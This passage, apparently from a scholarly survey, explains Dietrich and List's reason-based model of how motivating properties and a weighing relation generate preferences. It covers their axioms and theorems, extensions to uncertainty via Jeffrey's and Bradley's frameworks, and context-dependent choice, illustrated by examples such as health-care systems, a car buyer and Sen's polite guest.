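Dietrich and List consider an apparent counterexample to Axiom 2. A man would rather eat at McDonald's than at an organic vegan restaurant for teetotallers. Then the property "Bordeaux wine is served at dinner" starts to motivate him. Thinking about wine gives him a more sophisticated attitude to food, and he now prefers the vegan restaurant. Neither restaurant serves wine, so his preference seems to have changed because of a property that neither alternative has. Dietrich and List reply that a second property, "the food is sophisticated", also began to motivate him. The vegan restaurant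 has this property, so Axiom 2 allows the change.

This is a believable account of the diner, but a theorist could give a similar reply to any reversal. Any set of alternatives counts as a property in the model, so there is always some property that one restaurant has and the other lacks. If the theorist can add such a property to the diner's motivational state after seeing what the diner prefers, the theorist will never have to give up Axiom 2.

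The paper drafted in 2009 has similar axioms for dimensions, and in it Dietrich and List distinguish two interpretations of those axioms. On the first, the axioms are testable claims about how motivation affects preference, because a psychologist might have independent evidence of what motivates people from studying what they notice or imagine. On the second, the axioms are rules for identifying what motivates someone. If a set of dimensions leads to a violation, the theorist must have specified the dimensions wrongly or left out one that matters. Dietrich and List do not commit to either interpretation. Their reply about the wine fits the second, on which no observation could refute Axiom 2.

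Even so, the reply is testable. If only two properties, wine and sophisticated food, have started to motivate the diner, his preferences among places with plain food and no wine should not have changed. If he has also switched from one burger chain to another, Dietrich and List would need a third new property, and each addition would make the explanation less believable.

To answer the more general worry that their model could explain anything, Dietrich and List show how to add hypotheses to it. A researcher could specify which motivational states are possible, which observable situations produce them, or how the agent weighs properties. Any one of these restrictions can be enough to yield a prediction. For example, if no more than three properties ever motivate the agent at once, each alternative has one of at most 2³ = 8 combinations of motivating properties, so by Axiom 1 she can never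 sort the alternatives into more than eight levels of preference. Such predictions test the model and the added hypothesis together, so a theorist can always blame a failed prediction on the hypothesis. Dietrich and List accept this and point out that other sciences face the same problem. Axiom 2 is therefore about as falsifiable as the independent evidence about motivation allows, and the wine example includes no such evidence.

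Axiom 2 is also weaker than it may seem, because it covers only new properties that *neither* alternative has. Suppose the diner can have fish or steak, both served with Bordeaux. He prefers the fish until the wine starts to matter to him, then switches to the steak because it goes better with Bordeaux. Axiom 2 permits this because both meals have the new property. Dietrich and List also state a stronger Axiom 3, under which a new property can't affect a preference between two alternatives that both have it. They do not defend it in general, because it rules out cases like this one, in which the effect of one property depends on another. Osherson and Weinstein, who developed a logic of reasons for preference partly in response to the model, described its axioms as "remarkably weak".

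### One ranking behind many

Dietrich and List's first theorem applies if, whenever M and M′ are possible motivational states, the properties that they share also form a possible state. Under this assumption, an agent satisfies Axioms 1 and 2 if and only if there is a single *weighing relation*, ≥, over combinations of properties such that, in every motivational state M:

x ≽<sub>M</sub> y if and only if M<sub>x</sub> ≥ M<sub>y</sub>

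To compare two alternatives, one lists the motivating properties of each and looks up which combination ranks higher. The traveller ranks the empty combination ∅ above both {a little late} and {pays a fare}, and ranks {a little late} above {very late}. These rankings are enough to produce her preferences both before and after she retires.

Dietrich and List illustrate the theorem with four possible health-care systems, which differ in whether health care is available to everyone (property A) and whether it is cheap for the agent (property C). The agent may be motivated by either property, both, or neither.

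| What motivates her | Her preferences |
|---|---|
| A and C | Available and cheap ≻ available only ≻ cheap only ≻ neither |
| A | Available and cheap ~ available only ≻ cheap only ~ neither |
| C | Available and cheap ~ cheap only ≻ available only ~ neither |
| Nothing | Indifferent between all four |

One weighing relation generates all four rows:

{A, C} > {A} > {C} > ∅

When only C motivates her, for example, the two cheap systems each have the combination {C} and the two expensive ones have ∅. Since {C} ranks above ∅, she prefers either cheap system to either expensive one. She is indifferent between the two cheap systems because the difference between them does not motivate her.

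The first row determines the other three. There are 75 ways to rank four alternatives if ties are allowed, so without the axioms an agent could have any of 75⁴ sets of rankings across the four states, or more than 31 million. The axioms allow only 75 of these, one for each ranking of the four combinations. For instance, they rule out an agent who prefers "available only" to "neither" when both properties motivate her but has the opposite preference when only availability does. Neither system is cheap, so by Axiom 2 her preference between them can't depend on whether cheapness motivates her.

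The hard part of the proof is showing that different motivational states never require contradictory rankings of the same two combinations. Suppose x in state M has the same motivating properties as x′ in state M′, and y in M has the same ones as y′ in M′. The agent then has to rank x and y in M just as she ranks x′ and y′ in M′. To show that she does, Dietrich and List consider the intersection M ∩ M′, the state in which only the properties common to both motivate her.

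1. All the motivating properties that x and y have in M also belong to M′. So any property that is in M but not in M′ is false of both x and y. By Axiom 2, the agent ranks x and y in M ∩ M′ as she does in M.
2. By the same argument, she ranks x′ and y′ in M ∩ M′ as she does in M′.
3. In M ∩ M′, x and x′ have the same motivating properties, and so do y and y′. By Axiom 1 she is indifferent within each pair. Since her preferences are transitive, she ranks x and y as she ranks x′ and y′.

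One can therefore define the weighing relation between two combinations from any state in which the agent compares them, because their ranking is the same in every such state. Two combinations that the agent never compares can be ranked in any way, since their ranking doesn't affect the agent's preferences.

Dietrich and List also give an abstract example of what can go wrong if M ∩ M′ is not a possible state. One hotel is cheap and central, a second is cheap and quiet, and a third has none of these properties. When price and location motivate a guest, she prefers the second hotel to the third and is indifferent between the first and the third. When price and quiet motivate her, she prefers the third hotel to the first and is indifferent between the second and the third. When all three properties motivate her, she is indifferent between all the hotels.

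These preferences satisfy both axioms, but no weighing relation fits them. In each strict comparison with the hotel that has no attractions, cheapness is the only motivating property either hotel has, and it counts in favour of a hotel in one state and against a hotel in the other. The axioms would rule out these preferences if there were also a state in which cheapness alone motivated the guest. In that state, Axiom 2 would require her to prefer the quiet hotel to the one with no attractions, and that one to the central hotel, but Axiom 1 would require her to be indifferent between the quiet and central hotels, since both are cheap.

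### A buyer whose weighing relation is cyclic

An agent's preferences can be transitive in every state even if her weighing relation is not. Dietrich and List show this with a market that offers only three cars. The Monster Hummer is fast (F) and big (B), the Sports Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly (E), and the Family Hybrid is big and environmentally friendly. Any set of these three properties can motivate the buyer.

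| What motivates her | Her preferences |
|---|---|
| F and B | Hummer ≻ Beetle ≻ Hybrid |
| B and E | Hybrid ≻ Hummer ≻ Beetle |
| F and E | Beetle ≻ Hybrid ≻ Hummer |
| F | Hummer ~ Beetle ≻ Hybrid |
| B | Hummer ~ Hybrid ≻ Beetle |
| E | Beetle ~ Hybrid ≻ Hummer |
| All three, or nothing | Indifferent between all three |

When F and B motivate her, the Beetle has only the property F and the Hybrid has only B. She prefers the Beetle, so {F} > {B}. The second row gives {B} > {E}, because the Hummer is big, the Beetle is environmentally friendly, and speed does not motivate her there. But the third row gives {E} > {F}, so the weighing relation is cyclic.

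The axioms do not prevent this because Axiom 2 never applies to these cars. Each of the three properties is false of only one car, so no new motivating property can be false of two different cars. When all three properties motivate the buyer, she compares only {F, B}, {F, E} and {B, E}, which she ranks equally. She never has to rank speed alone, size alone and environmental friendliness alone in a single state.

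Dietrich and List then imagine a wider market, with a Ferrari that is only fast, an old diesel van that is only big, an "Eco-Prius" that is only environmentally friendly, and an East German Trabant that is none of the three. By Axiom 2, the buyer must rank the Ferrari and the van the same way whether or not environmental friendliness also motivates her, since neither vehicle has it. The same goes for the other pairs. If she kept her cyclic weighing relation, then with all three properties motivating her she would prefer the Ferrari to the van, the van to the Eco-Prius and the Eco-Prius to the Ferrari. The model requires transitive preferences in every state, so she cannot keep the cyclic relation in the wider market. Dietrich and List say the wider market gives her an "Olympian perspective".

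In the original market, her choices could follow the cycle only if her motivational state changed from one comparison to the next. Dietrich and List (2016) develop this possibility into an account of choices that vary with their context in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*.

### Weak independence

The wider market satisfies the condition Dietrich and List call *weak independence*. A combination of possible reasons is consistent if some alternative has all of them, perhaps along with others. The set P is weakly independent if, for every consistent combination, some alternative has exactly those possible reasons. In the three-car market, {F} is consistent because the Hummer is fast, but no car has F alone, so the condition fails.

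Their second theorem is that, if P is weakly independent, an agent satisfies Axioms 1 and 2 if and only if there is a complete and transitive weighing relation that generates her preferences in every state. The proof uses larger motivational states, whereas the proof of the first theorem used smaller ones. Suppose S ranks at least as high as T in one state, and T at least as high as U in another. Dietrich and List assume that some possible state contains all the properties in both states. Weak independence supplies an alternative with exactly the properties in S, another with exactly those in T and a third with exactly those in U. In the larger state, the agent weakly prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, so she weakly prefers the first to the third. Therefore S ranks at least as high as U.

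The assumption about larger states excludes some of the crowding out that the model otherwise allows. If money and charity can never motivate a blood donor at the same time, no possible state contains both. The second theorem then cannot apply to him, although the first still can.

Weak independence is itself quite demanding. It fails whenever one possible reason entails another. For example, any meal that costs less than £10 also costs less than £20, so no meal has the first property without the second. It also fails if a property and its negation are both possible reasons, because the empty combination counts as consistent and no alternative could lack both. Dietrich and List write that little depends on how broadly one defines P, and they allow it to contain every property. The breadth of P does matter little for the first theorem, but the second never applies to a P that broad.

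A more careful choice of P often solves the problem. For example, replacing "less than £20" with "from £10 to £20" removes the overlap with "less than £10". In the car example, adding imaginary cars is enough, provided the buyer has preferences about them. If weak independence fails, the weighing relation may still be acyclic, but the axioms no longer guarantee it.

### Adding up weights

The simplest kind of weighing gives every possible reason R a number w(R), which is positive if the reason counts in favour of an alternative and negative if it counts against. The agent adds up the weights of the motivating properties that each alternative has, and prefers the one with the higher total:

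x ≽<sub>M</sub> y if and only if Σ w(R) for R in M<sub>x</sub> ≥ Σ w(R) for R in M<sub>y</sub>

In the health-care example, Dietrich and List give availability a weight of 2 and cheapness a weight of 1. The combinations {A, C}, {A}, {C} and ∅ then have totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which put them in the same order as the weighing relation does. Weights of 10 and 1 would produce the same four rows of preferences. As with utilities, the sizes of the numbers matter only under uncertainty, for which Dietrich and List use a numerical *weighing function*, W.

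Dietrich and List also use additive weights to show how the same weighing relation can lead to opposite behaviour. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The possible reasons are properties such as "player 1 gets 2", and the weight of each is the amount of money in it. If only her own payoffs motivate player 1, she should defect, because she gets more that way whatever player 2 does. If player 2's payoffs motivate her as well, she adds both players' payoffs together. Cooperating then gives a total of 4 instead of 3 if player 2 cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 if player 2 defects, so she should cooperate either way.

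In cases like these, a reason has the same weight whatever other reasons are present. Philosophers call the view that reasons generally work like this *atomism*, or generalism, and its denial *holism*, or particularism. The model is compatible with both. Suppose someone likes sweetness in a fresh-looking pear but finds it sickly in a discoloured one. Her weighing relation might be:

{sweet} > ∅ > {discoloured} > {sweet, discoloured}

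No additive weights can represent this ranking. Sweetness would need a positive weight because {sweet} ranks above ∅, and a negative weight because {discoloured} ranks above {sweet, discoloured}. Dietrich and List conclude that without additive weights, whether a reason counts for or against an alternative may depend on what else is true of that alternative.

An atomist could answer by treating "sweet and discoloured" as a further reason. If sweetness has a weight of 1, discolouration −1 and their conjunction −2, a pear with both properties has a total of −2, which gives the right ranking. The model allows P to contain conjunctions, but this conjunction entails both sweetness and discolouration, so weak independence fails. Whether a person's reasons look atomistic therefore depends partly on which properties the theorist admits as reasons. Sher (2018), in *Comparative Value and the Weight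 of Reasons*, likewise observes that it is unclear how weights combine when reasons have logical and substantive relations to one another.

In the paper drafted in 2009, Dietrich and List proved from their axioms that, if preferences are continuous and at least three dimensions can affect them, the utility of an alternative is the sum of the values of its positions on the dimensions that motivate the agent. If two dimensions interact, the theorist has to merge them into one. The 2013 model lets properties interact without merging them, but its conclusion is weaker. To derive a *separable* weighing relation, in which adding the same properties to two combinations never changes which ranks higher, Dietrich and List need Axiom 3 and a further assumption about which states are possible. The diner who switches from fish to steak when he starts to think about the wine has a weighing relation that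 is not separable.

### Judgements or dispositions

Dietrich and List offer two interpretations of the weighing relation. On the *cognitivist* interpretation, it consists of judgements about which combinations of properties are better. When {A} ranks above {C}, the agent judges that universal availability is better than a low price for herself. The truth of such a judgement might be independent of her or depend on facts about her, or the judgement might not be capable of truth at all. On the *non-cognitivist* interpretation, the weighing relation consists of dispositions to prefer. The agent is disposed to prefer alternatives with A to alternatives with C if both properties motivate her, but she needn't have an opinion about which is better.

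Dietrich and List acknowledge that the car buyer's cycle is harder to make sense of on the cognitivist interpretation. She would have to judge that speed is better than size, size better than environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness better than speed, and most people would regard these judgements as inconsistent. The same rankings, understood as dispositions, are merely odd, because each appears in a different motivational state.

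However, the cognitivist interpretation explains more. A judgement that universal health care matters more than low prices is a reason the agent could give for her preference, whereas a disposition to prefer universal health care is close to the preference itself. The disposition does add a link between motivational states, so someone who knew how the agent ranked the health-care systems when both properties motivated her could predict her ranking in the other three states.

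### Motivating and normative reasons

The properties that motivate a person may differ from those that give her good reasons. If a man prefers to drive recklessly, the danger to himself and others is a *normative* reason against doing so, even if he does not care about it. Dietrich and List mainly aim to explain people's actual preferences, but they point out that the same formalism can describe the preferences people ought to have. One replaces M with a set N of normative reasons and reads ≽<sub>N</sub> as the agent's ideal preference order. The theorems still hold, but it takes ethics or a theory of prudence to determine which reasons belong in N and how to weigh them.

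On this approach, an agent needs both acceptable reasons and an acceptable way of weighing them to justify a preference. If a policy maker supports invading a country because it would make oil cheap, the price of oil explains her preference, but Dietrich and List know of no mainstream theory of just war that would accept it as a justification. Her preference could also be unjustified if she considered all the right reasons but gave some of them too much weight. In the two-player game, a utilitarian who wants to maximise the total payoff would accept how the selfish player weighs money and object only that she ignores the other player's money.

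A preference can also be *justifiable* even if the agent did not arrive at it in a justified way, as long as some acceptable set of reasons and some acceptable weighing relation would have led to the same preference. According to Dietrich and List, people take advantage of this when they defend a decision afterwards with good reasons that played no part in it.

The distinction between reasons and weights also applies to disagreements. Suppose two voters both have the weighing relation from the health-care example, but only availability motivates the first and only cost motivates the second. The first prefers a universal, expensive system to a cheap, restricted one, and the second prefers the reverse. If discussion leads both to care about both properties, they will agree on the universal system. But if the second voter instead ranks {C} above {A}, they will still disagree even then. Dietrich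 and List leave open whether deliberation can change how someone weighs reasons, though they note that many debates in moral philosophy are about how much weight different reasons should have.

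## From combinations of properties to the desirability of any proposition

The two voters who disagree about health care know exactly which systems they are comparing, but in practice they would have to vote on a reform and guess what it would lead to. To cover such choices, Dietrich and List extend their model from alternatives to *prospects*. A prospect assigns probabilities to alternatives, and a *sure* prospect gives one alternative a probability of 1. Dietrich and List assume that in each motivational state the agent ranks prospects by expected utility, for some utility function on the alternatives. Two further axioms connect the utility functions for different states.

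### Weights under uncertainty

Axiom 1*. The agent is indifferent between two sure prospects if they have the same motivating properties.

Axiom 2*. If new properties begin to motivate the agent, and each of these properties has probability zero under both of two prospects, then her preference between the two prospects stays the same.

Axiom 1* restates Axiom 1 in new terms, but Axiom 2* is stronger than Axiom 2 because it also covers gambles. Suppose an agent cares whether health care is available to everyone and whether it is cheap for her. She is indifferent between the certainty of a system that is available to everyone but expensive and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of a system that is both available and cheap and a one-third chance of one that is neither. Now suppose short waiting times begin to matter to her too, although none of these systems has them. Since she still ranks the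 three systems in the same order, Axiom 2 would allow her to become more cautious and refuse the gamble unless the chance of the best system rose to nine-tenths, but Axiom 2* would rule out this change.

Dietrich and List could explain the diner's sudden liking for the vegan restaurant by saying that another property, sophisticated food, had begun to motivate him. That reply is harder to give here because being safe is a feature of a prospect, whereas the properties in their model belong to alternatives. A theorist would have to include the gamble in the description of the outcome, so that getting a bad system after turning down a safe option counted as a different alternative from simply getting a bad system.

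Theorem 2* applies if the set of possible reasons is weakly independent, meaning that for every consistent combination some alternative has exactly those possible reasons. An agent then satisfies Axioms 1* and 2* if and only if there is a weighing function W, which gives each combination a number, such that in every state M her utility for an alternative x is:

u<sub>M</sub>(x) = W(M<sub>x</sub>)

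She ranks prospects by the expected value of this utility. (In generalised conditioning, W stood for the agent's new desirability function. From here on it stands only for the weighing function.)

Dietrich and List omit the proof, which they describe as much more technical than their others. But a short argument is enough if there are only finitely many possible motivational states. They assume that for any two possible states, some possible state contains both, so in the finite case one possible state contains all the others.

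1. For each combination S of properties in the largest state, weak independence supplies an alternative that has exactly those possible reasons. Let W(S) be the agent's utility for it in the largest state.
2. Now take a smaller state M. Replace each alternative x with a stand-in whose only possible reasons are the properties of x that motivate her in M. By Axiom 1*, in M she is indifferent between x and its stand-in.
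3. The stand-ins have no possible reasons outside M. By Axiom 2*, she therefore ranks gambles among them in M just as she does in the largest state, which is by the expected value of W.

Without weak independence, Dietrich and List prove only Theorem 1*, which gives a single weighing relation over probability distributions on combinations. The car buyer example shows why there may be no weighing function. Her rankings of speed, size and environmental friendliness form a cycle, and three numbers cannot be ordered in a cycle. Axiom 2* does not rule out these rankings, because each property is false of only one of the three cars, so two prospects that both exclude a property must both give the same car for certain.

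W is unique up to positive affine transformation on the combinations that the agent's preferences involve, which means that one can multiply it by any positive number and add any constant, but make no other change. In the health-care example, weights of 2 for availability and 1 for cheapness gave the same rankings as weights of 10 and 1, but the two sets of weights can rank gambles differently. Suppose one option is a system that is certain to be cheap but not available to everyone, and the other is a gamble with equal chances of a system that is available to everyone but expensive and a system that is neither available to everyone nor cheap. With weights of 2 and 1, both options are worth 1. With weights of 10 and 1, the gamble is worth 5 and the sure option is still worth 1.

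### Adding Jeffrey's formula

The next step is to combine the weighing function with Jeffrey's formula. The result is a derivation from the two theories, not a theorem that Dietrich and List or Bradley state. If W(M<sub>x</sub>) is the value of each alternative x in a proposition β, one can group together the alternatives that have the same motivating properties, and Jeffrey's formula becomes:

V<sub>M</sub>(β) = Σ P(S | β) W(S)

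The sum runs over the combinations of motivating properties that an alternative can have. P(S | β) is the probability, given β, that the alternative that comes about has all the motivating properties in S and no others. Subtracting Σ P(S) W(S) from every value gives the tautology a desirability of 0.

In *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (2006), Bradley sums up the idea behind such formulas in the slogan that no prospect is better than its best realisation or worse than its worst. Here, the desirability of β before normalisation must lie between the highest and lowest weights of the combinations that β leaves possible. Bradley also extends the theory to conditional prospects, which are common in election promises. Suppose a party promises that health care will be available and cheap if the economy grows, and available but expensive if it does not. If growth has a probability of one half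 and does not itself motivate the voter, the promise is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 on the first set of weights. As in Savage's theory, each value is multiplied by the probability of its condition. Bradley concludes that Savage and Jeffrey gave formulas for different kinds of prospect rather than rival theories.

The combination also avoids a difficulty in Jeffrey's theory. Bolker's representation theorem starts from preferences among propositions, and if desirabilities are bounded, those preferences may fit several different pairs of probability and desirability functions. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley avoids this by assuming that desirabilities are unbounded. Here they are bounded, because a weighing function on finitely many combinations always has a highest and a lowest value. But Dietrich and List's agent has preferences among all prospects, including ones whose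 probabilities do not match her beliefs, and these extra preferences fix W. However, Dietrich and List have to take probabilities as given, whereas Bolker derives them from preferences.

### A reform that loses support without new information

Suppose the weights are 3 for a system that is available and cheap, 2 for one that is available only, 1 for one that is cheap only and 0 for one that is neither. A voter thinks that a proposed reform would lead to these four systems with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. Without the reform, she thinks the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. When both properties motivate her, she favours the reform:

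V(reform) = 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.9  
V(no reform) = 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.1

Now suppose availability stops motivating her. Both of the cheap systems then have a weight of 1 and both of the expensive ones a weight of 0:

V(reform) = (0.2 + 0.1) × 1 = 0.3  
V(no reform) = (0.1 + 0.6) × 1 = 0.7

She now opposes the reform, although she has learned nothing about its effects and W has not changed. If she thinks the reform has a 50% chance of passing, the averages to subtract are 1.5 and 0.5, so the reform's desirability falls from 0.4 to −0.2.

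The formula also gives desirabilities to the properties themselves, and these can differ greatly from their weights. When only cheapness motivates her, the news that health care will be available to everyone has a desirability of −0.2. Availability no longer matters to her, but it is a sign that the reform has passed and that she will have to pay more. When both properties motivate her, cheapness adds 1 to the value of any system, yet "health care is cheap" is only 0.2 more desirable than "health care is not cheap", because a cheap system is less likely to be available to everyone. The weight is the difference cheapness makes between systems that are otherwise alike, while the desirability also includes whatever she expects to come with a low price. To infer her weights from how welcome she would find each piece of news, one would therefore also need to know her beliefs.

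New information could also have turned her against the reform. Suppose a study persuades her that the reform would probably fail, and her four probabilities given the reform become 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. If both properties still motivate her, the reform is now worth only 0.8, which is less than 1.1. If the study doesn't change how likely she thinks the reform is to pass, she has revised her beliefs by what Bradley calls *Adams conditioning*. This changes probabilities conditional on a proposition but not the probability of the proposition itself, whereas Jeffrey conditioning does the opposite. Dietrich and List distinguish "information-based" deliberation, which changes an agent's beliefs, from "reason-based" deliberation, which changes what motivates her, and they accept that the two often occur together. We can't tell from the voter's opinion of the reform which has happened, but we might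 be able to tell from her opinion of the alternatives. If she has only read the study, she still prefers a system that is available but not cheap to one that is cheap but not available. If availability has stopped motivating her, she prefers the cheap one.

An economist who believes in fixed tastes might treat the loss of motivation as new information too, as he could with the student who came to like the city. Dietrich and List doubt that this works in general. One objection is that the voter must already have given some probability to what she learned, so she cannot have been unaware of the possibility. Another is that learning only narrows the possibilities, so it cannot explain why someone switches back and forth between two preferences. The second objection holds for an agent who becomes certain of what she learns. But as Bradley points out in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, generalised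 conditioning is reversible as long as every cell keeps a positive probability, so uncertain evidence can explain repeated switching. The economist would still have to say what evidence the agent received each time.

Their example of a man fighting an alcohol addiction is harder to explain as learning. He refuses to enter a bar because he predicts that once he is inside, the tempting properties of wine will motivate him and reverse his present preference against drinking. If going in did nothing but give him information, he should expect to choose at least as well inside as outside, and he would have no reason to stay away. The economist could reply that the temptation is itself a drawback of going in, but would then need to explain why a man whose tastes have not changed expects to give in to it.

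### Which properties can be possible reasons

Theorem 2* applies only to a small, carefully chosen set of possible reasons, because weak independence fails if the set contains both a property and its negation, or if one possible reason entails another.

This excludes many sets that one can build with ordinary logic. If the set contains two compatible properties R and S, neither of which entails the other, it cannot also contain "R and S", which entails each of them, or "R or S", which each of them entails. In the health-care example, the theorem applies to availability and cheapness, but not if "available and cheap" or "expensive" is added as a third possible reason.

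Weak independence in effect requires that, for any alternative and any subset of the possible reasons it has, some alternative has exactly that subset. So no possible reason can follow from the others or be true of every alternative, although two possible reasons can be incompatible.

Dietrich and List do not mention that conjunctions and disjunctions cause this problem, although one of their footnotes allows the possible reasons to be closed under either. Their companion paper, *Where do preferences come from?*, treats properties as descriptions, so "at least 50 years old" and "at least 25 years of political experience" can be different properties even if they are true of the same election candidates. This allows for the effect of how someone describes a choice, but it is also incompatible with weak independence, because no candidate fits one description without the other. The theorems in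 that paper avoid the problem because they depend only on which motivational states are possible, but they do not cover uncertainty.

An agent may still have a weighing function W when weak independence fails. If her preferences come from such a function, she satisfies both axioms however many possible reasons there are, and the combined formula applies to her. But a theorist who starts with a richer set can no longer infer from the axioms that W exists and must instead assume it.

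One remedy is to choose a few basic properties and leave out everything definable from them. Leaving out conjunctions removes some motivational states, even though W can still assign {A, C} any value relative to {A} and {C}. Suppose the voter used to care about availability and cheapness separately and now cares only whether a system has both. Her new ranking puts one system above three that are tied. If "available and cheap" is a possible reason, it can be the only one that motivates her, which produces this ranking. Without it, none of the four remaining states does.

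The choice between a property and its negation also matters. The diner who preferred fish to steak switched to steak when he started to think about the Bordeaux that came with both. The axioms allow this switch if the new motivating property is "served with Bordeaux", which both meals have, but forbid it if the property is "served without Bordeaux", which neither meal has. The two properties draw the same distinction between meals, and the formal theory provides no way to choose between them. A psychologist might have evidence that people think about the presence of wine more readily than its absence, but for pairs such as "safe" and "dangerous" it is much less obvious which property should count as basic.

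### A change of motivation as generalised conditioning

The voter's change of mind is also a case of Bradley's generalised conditioning, on a partition with one cell for each combination of properties. All the alternatives in a cell have the same possible reasons, so they are equally desirable in any motivational state. If she supposes that a given cell is true, any further news has desirability 0, both before and after the change. Her conditional desirabilities are therefore rigid, and the new values of the cells, together with her unchanged beliefs, determine the desirability of every other proposition.

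Bradley's proof that rigid desires bring rigid beliefs doesn't apply here, because it requires some further proposition that would make the cell more or less desirable, and there is none within these cells. We therefore have to assume separately that the voter's beliefs stay the same.

Because her weights are additive, the coarser partition into availability and its absence is also enough. When availability stops motivating her, its desirability falls from 0.8 to −0.2, and the desirability of its absence rises from −0.8 to 0.2. Cheapness still adds 1 to a system's value whether or not the system is available, so her conditional desirabilities given each cell stay the same, as rigidity requires. Generalised conditioning on the two cells gives the reform a new desirability of −0.2, as before. If cheapness had added more value to an available system than to an unavailable one, rigidity would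 have failed and the calculation would have needed all four cells.

The two accounts differ in which new values they allow. Under Bradley's rule, the four cells can take any values whose probability-weighted average is 0. Dietrich and List allow only the values that W generates, which in this example means one of four rows (before normalisation):

| What motivates her | Available and cheap | Available only | Cheap only | Neither |
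|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The student who came to like city life is a good test of this restriction. Her original values fit additive weights of 5 for a garden and 3 for the centre. She had no overall preference about location because gardens are rarer in the centre, which exactly cancelled its advantage. Afterwards the weight of a garden is still 5, but the weight of the centre is 13. Bradley's rule takes the new value of the centre as given and derives the rest of her new values from it. Dietrich and List's model does not allow a weight to change from 3 to 13, so they would have to say that a second property of the centre has begun to motivate her. Perhaps she had always valued the short walk to lectures, and now she also values lively streets, with a weight of 10.

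This explanation does not work if properties are sets of alternatives and there are only four flats. The two flats close to lectures are also the two on lively streets, so the two properties are the same set. To tell them apart, Dietrich and List would need further alternatives, such as a flat in a lively suburb. The explanation would then imply that the student should now like lively suburbs too, which one could check. Bradley's rule does not imply this, because it does not explain why the centre became more attractive.

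Strohmaier and Messerli argue that a fixed weighing relation rules out changes that people can plainly undergo. They imagine a student, Paris, choosing between a medicine course taught by a great professor and a physics course with a lot of mathematics. Her weighing relation ranks a great professor alone first, then neither property, then both, and mathematics alone last. Whichever of these properties motivate her, she can never strictly prefer physics to medicine. If she became an ardent student of mathematics, her weighing relation would have to change. They see no principle of rationality that would prevent this and think it would be bold to propose a psychological law that did. Dietrich and List could again look for a new motivating property, perhaps the elegance of mathematical proofs. But without independent evidence that Paris had begun to notice elegance, this would only protect the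 theory from a counterexample.

A theorist might want some restriction on new values without requiring a fixed W. Hansson's model, which Grüne-Yanoff compares with Bradley's, keeps the new preferences as similar as possible to the old ones. As Strohmaier and Messerli explain, one way to measure similarity is to count the statements of weak preference that are true only before or only after the change. Suppose the voter comes to prefer "cheap only" to "available only". The smallest change swaps those two systems and leaves the best and worst in place, which alters two statements. Dietrich and List's model cannot produce that ranking with these weights. If availability has stopped motivating her, she must also become indifferent between the two cheap systems and between the two expensive ones, which alters four statements. Asking her whether she still prefers an available and cheap system to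 one that is only cheap would help decide between the two models.

Strohmaier and Messerli also doubt that Dietrich and List have explained a change in fundamental preferences. They think the weighing relation is so similar to a preference relation that it should be treated as one, with preferences among alternatives derived from it. On this reading, Dietrich and List are closer to Stigler and Becker than they appear, since both explain changing preferences by something other than a change in the agent's most basic ranking. But unlike Stigler and Becker, Dietrich and List allow that ranking, the weighing relation, to differ from person to person.

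## Context, choice data and what makes a property a reason, 2012 to 2023

In their 2013 papers, Dietrich and List take an agent's motivating properties as given. To apply the model, one must first find out what those properties are, and this was the weak point in their reply about the diner who suddenly preferred vegan food. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), they start from the agent's choices instead. They ask which patterns of choice could have come from motivating properties and a weighing relation, and how much an observer can infer about either.

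### Options and contexts

An *option* is something the agent can choose, such as a slice of cake. A *context* is a situation in which she chooses from a particular set of options, and it can include other features such as background music or room temperature. Her *choice function* lists the option she chooses in each context, or several options if they tie. An alternative corresponds to an option together with its context, so it is more specific than an option, which can be available in many contexts.

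Properties now belong to option-context pairs. An *option property*, such as being low in fat, depends only on the option. A *context property*, such as chocolate being on the table, depends only on the context. A *relational property*, such as being the largest slice on offer, depends on both.

M(K) is the set of properties that motivate the agent in context K. She sees each option as the combination of motivating properties it has in that context. Her weighing relation, which is the same in every context, ranks these combinations, and she chooses the option whose combination ranks highest. Dietrich and List also require that the same properties motivate her in any two contexts that have the same context properties. A theorist who says that her motivation has changed must therefore identify a difference between the contexts that could explain it.

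The context can affect her in two ways. Her motivation is *context-variant* if different properties motivate her in different contexts. It is *context-related* if relational or context properties are among those that motivate her, so that she cares about the context itself or about how an option compares with the others. Dietrich and List illustrate the possible combinations with four dinner guests choosing fruit from a basket:

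| | The same properties always motivate | Motivating properties vary |
|---|---|---|
| Only option properties motivate | Bonnie always takes the largest fruit | Coco takes any fruit, but takes the largest if the smell of chocolate makes him hungry |
| Relational or context properties also motivate | Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, and otherwise takes the largest | William is as polite as Pauline until he smells chocolate, then takes the largest |

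Dietrich and List associate context-variance with lapses of rationality, and context-relatedness with more sophisticated behaviour such as following social norms, but they do not claim that either association always holds.

### A polite guest and a shopper who reads labels

The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who is too polite to take the largest slice of cake. He takes the medium slice when offered a big, a medium and a small one, but takes the small slice when offered only the medium and the small. No fixed ranking of slices can explain both choices, because he chooses medium over small in one context and small over medium in the other.

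The model can explain them if "polite" is the relational property of not being the largest slice on offer. Suppose size and politeness always motivate him, and he has this weighing relation:

{medium, polite} > {small, polite} > {big} > {medium}

When there are three slices, choosing the medium one is polite, and it ranks highest. When the big slice is gone, choosing the medium one is no longer polite, and the small one ranks above it. The chooser's motivation is context-related but not context-variant.

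For an example of framing, suppose a shopper can buy either a yoghurt that is one-fifth fat or some fruit. She buys the yoghurt when its label reads "80% fat-free" and the fruit when the label reads "20% fat". Dietrich and List use these two descriptions to show that people can respond differently to properties that are true of exactly the same foods. On their account, each label makes a different property motivate her. The fruit fits neither description, so her weighing relation is:

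{80% fat-free} > ∅ > {20% fat}

Her motivation varies with the context, but she cares only about option properties. She need not care about the labels themselves, or even notice that they affect her.

### When choices fit the model

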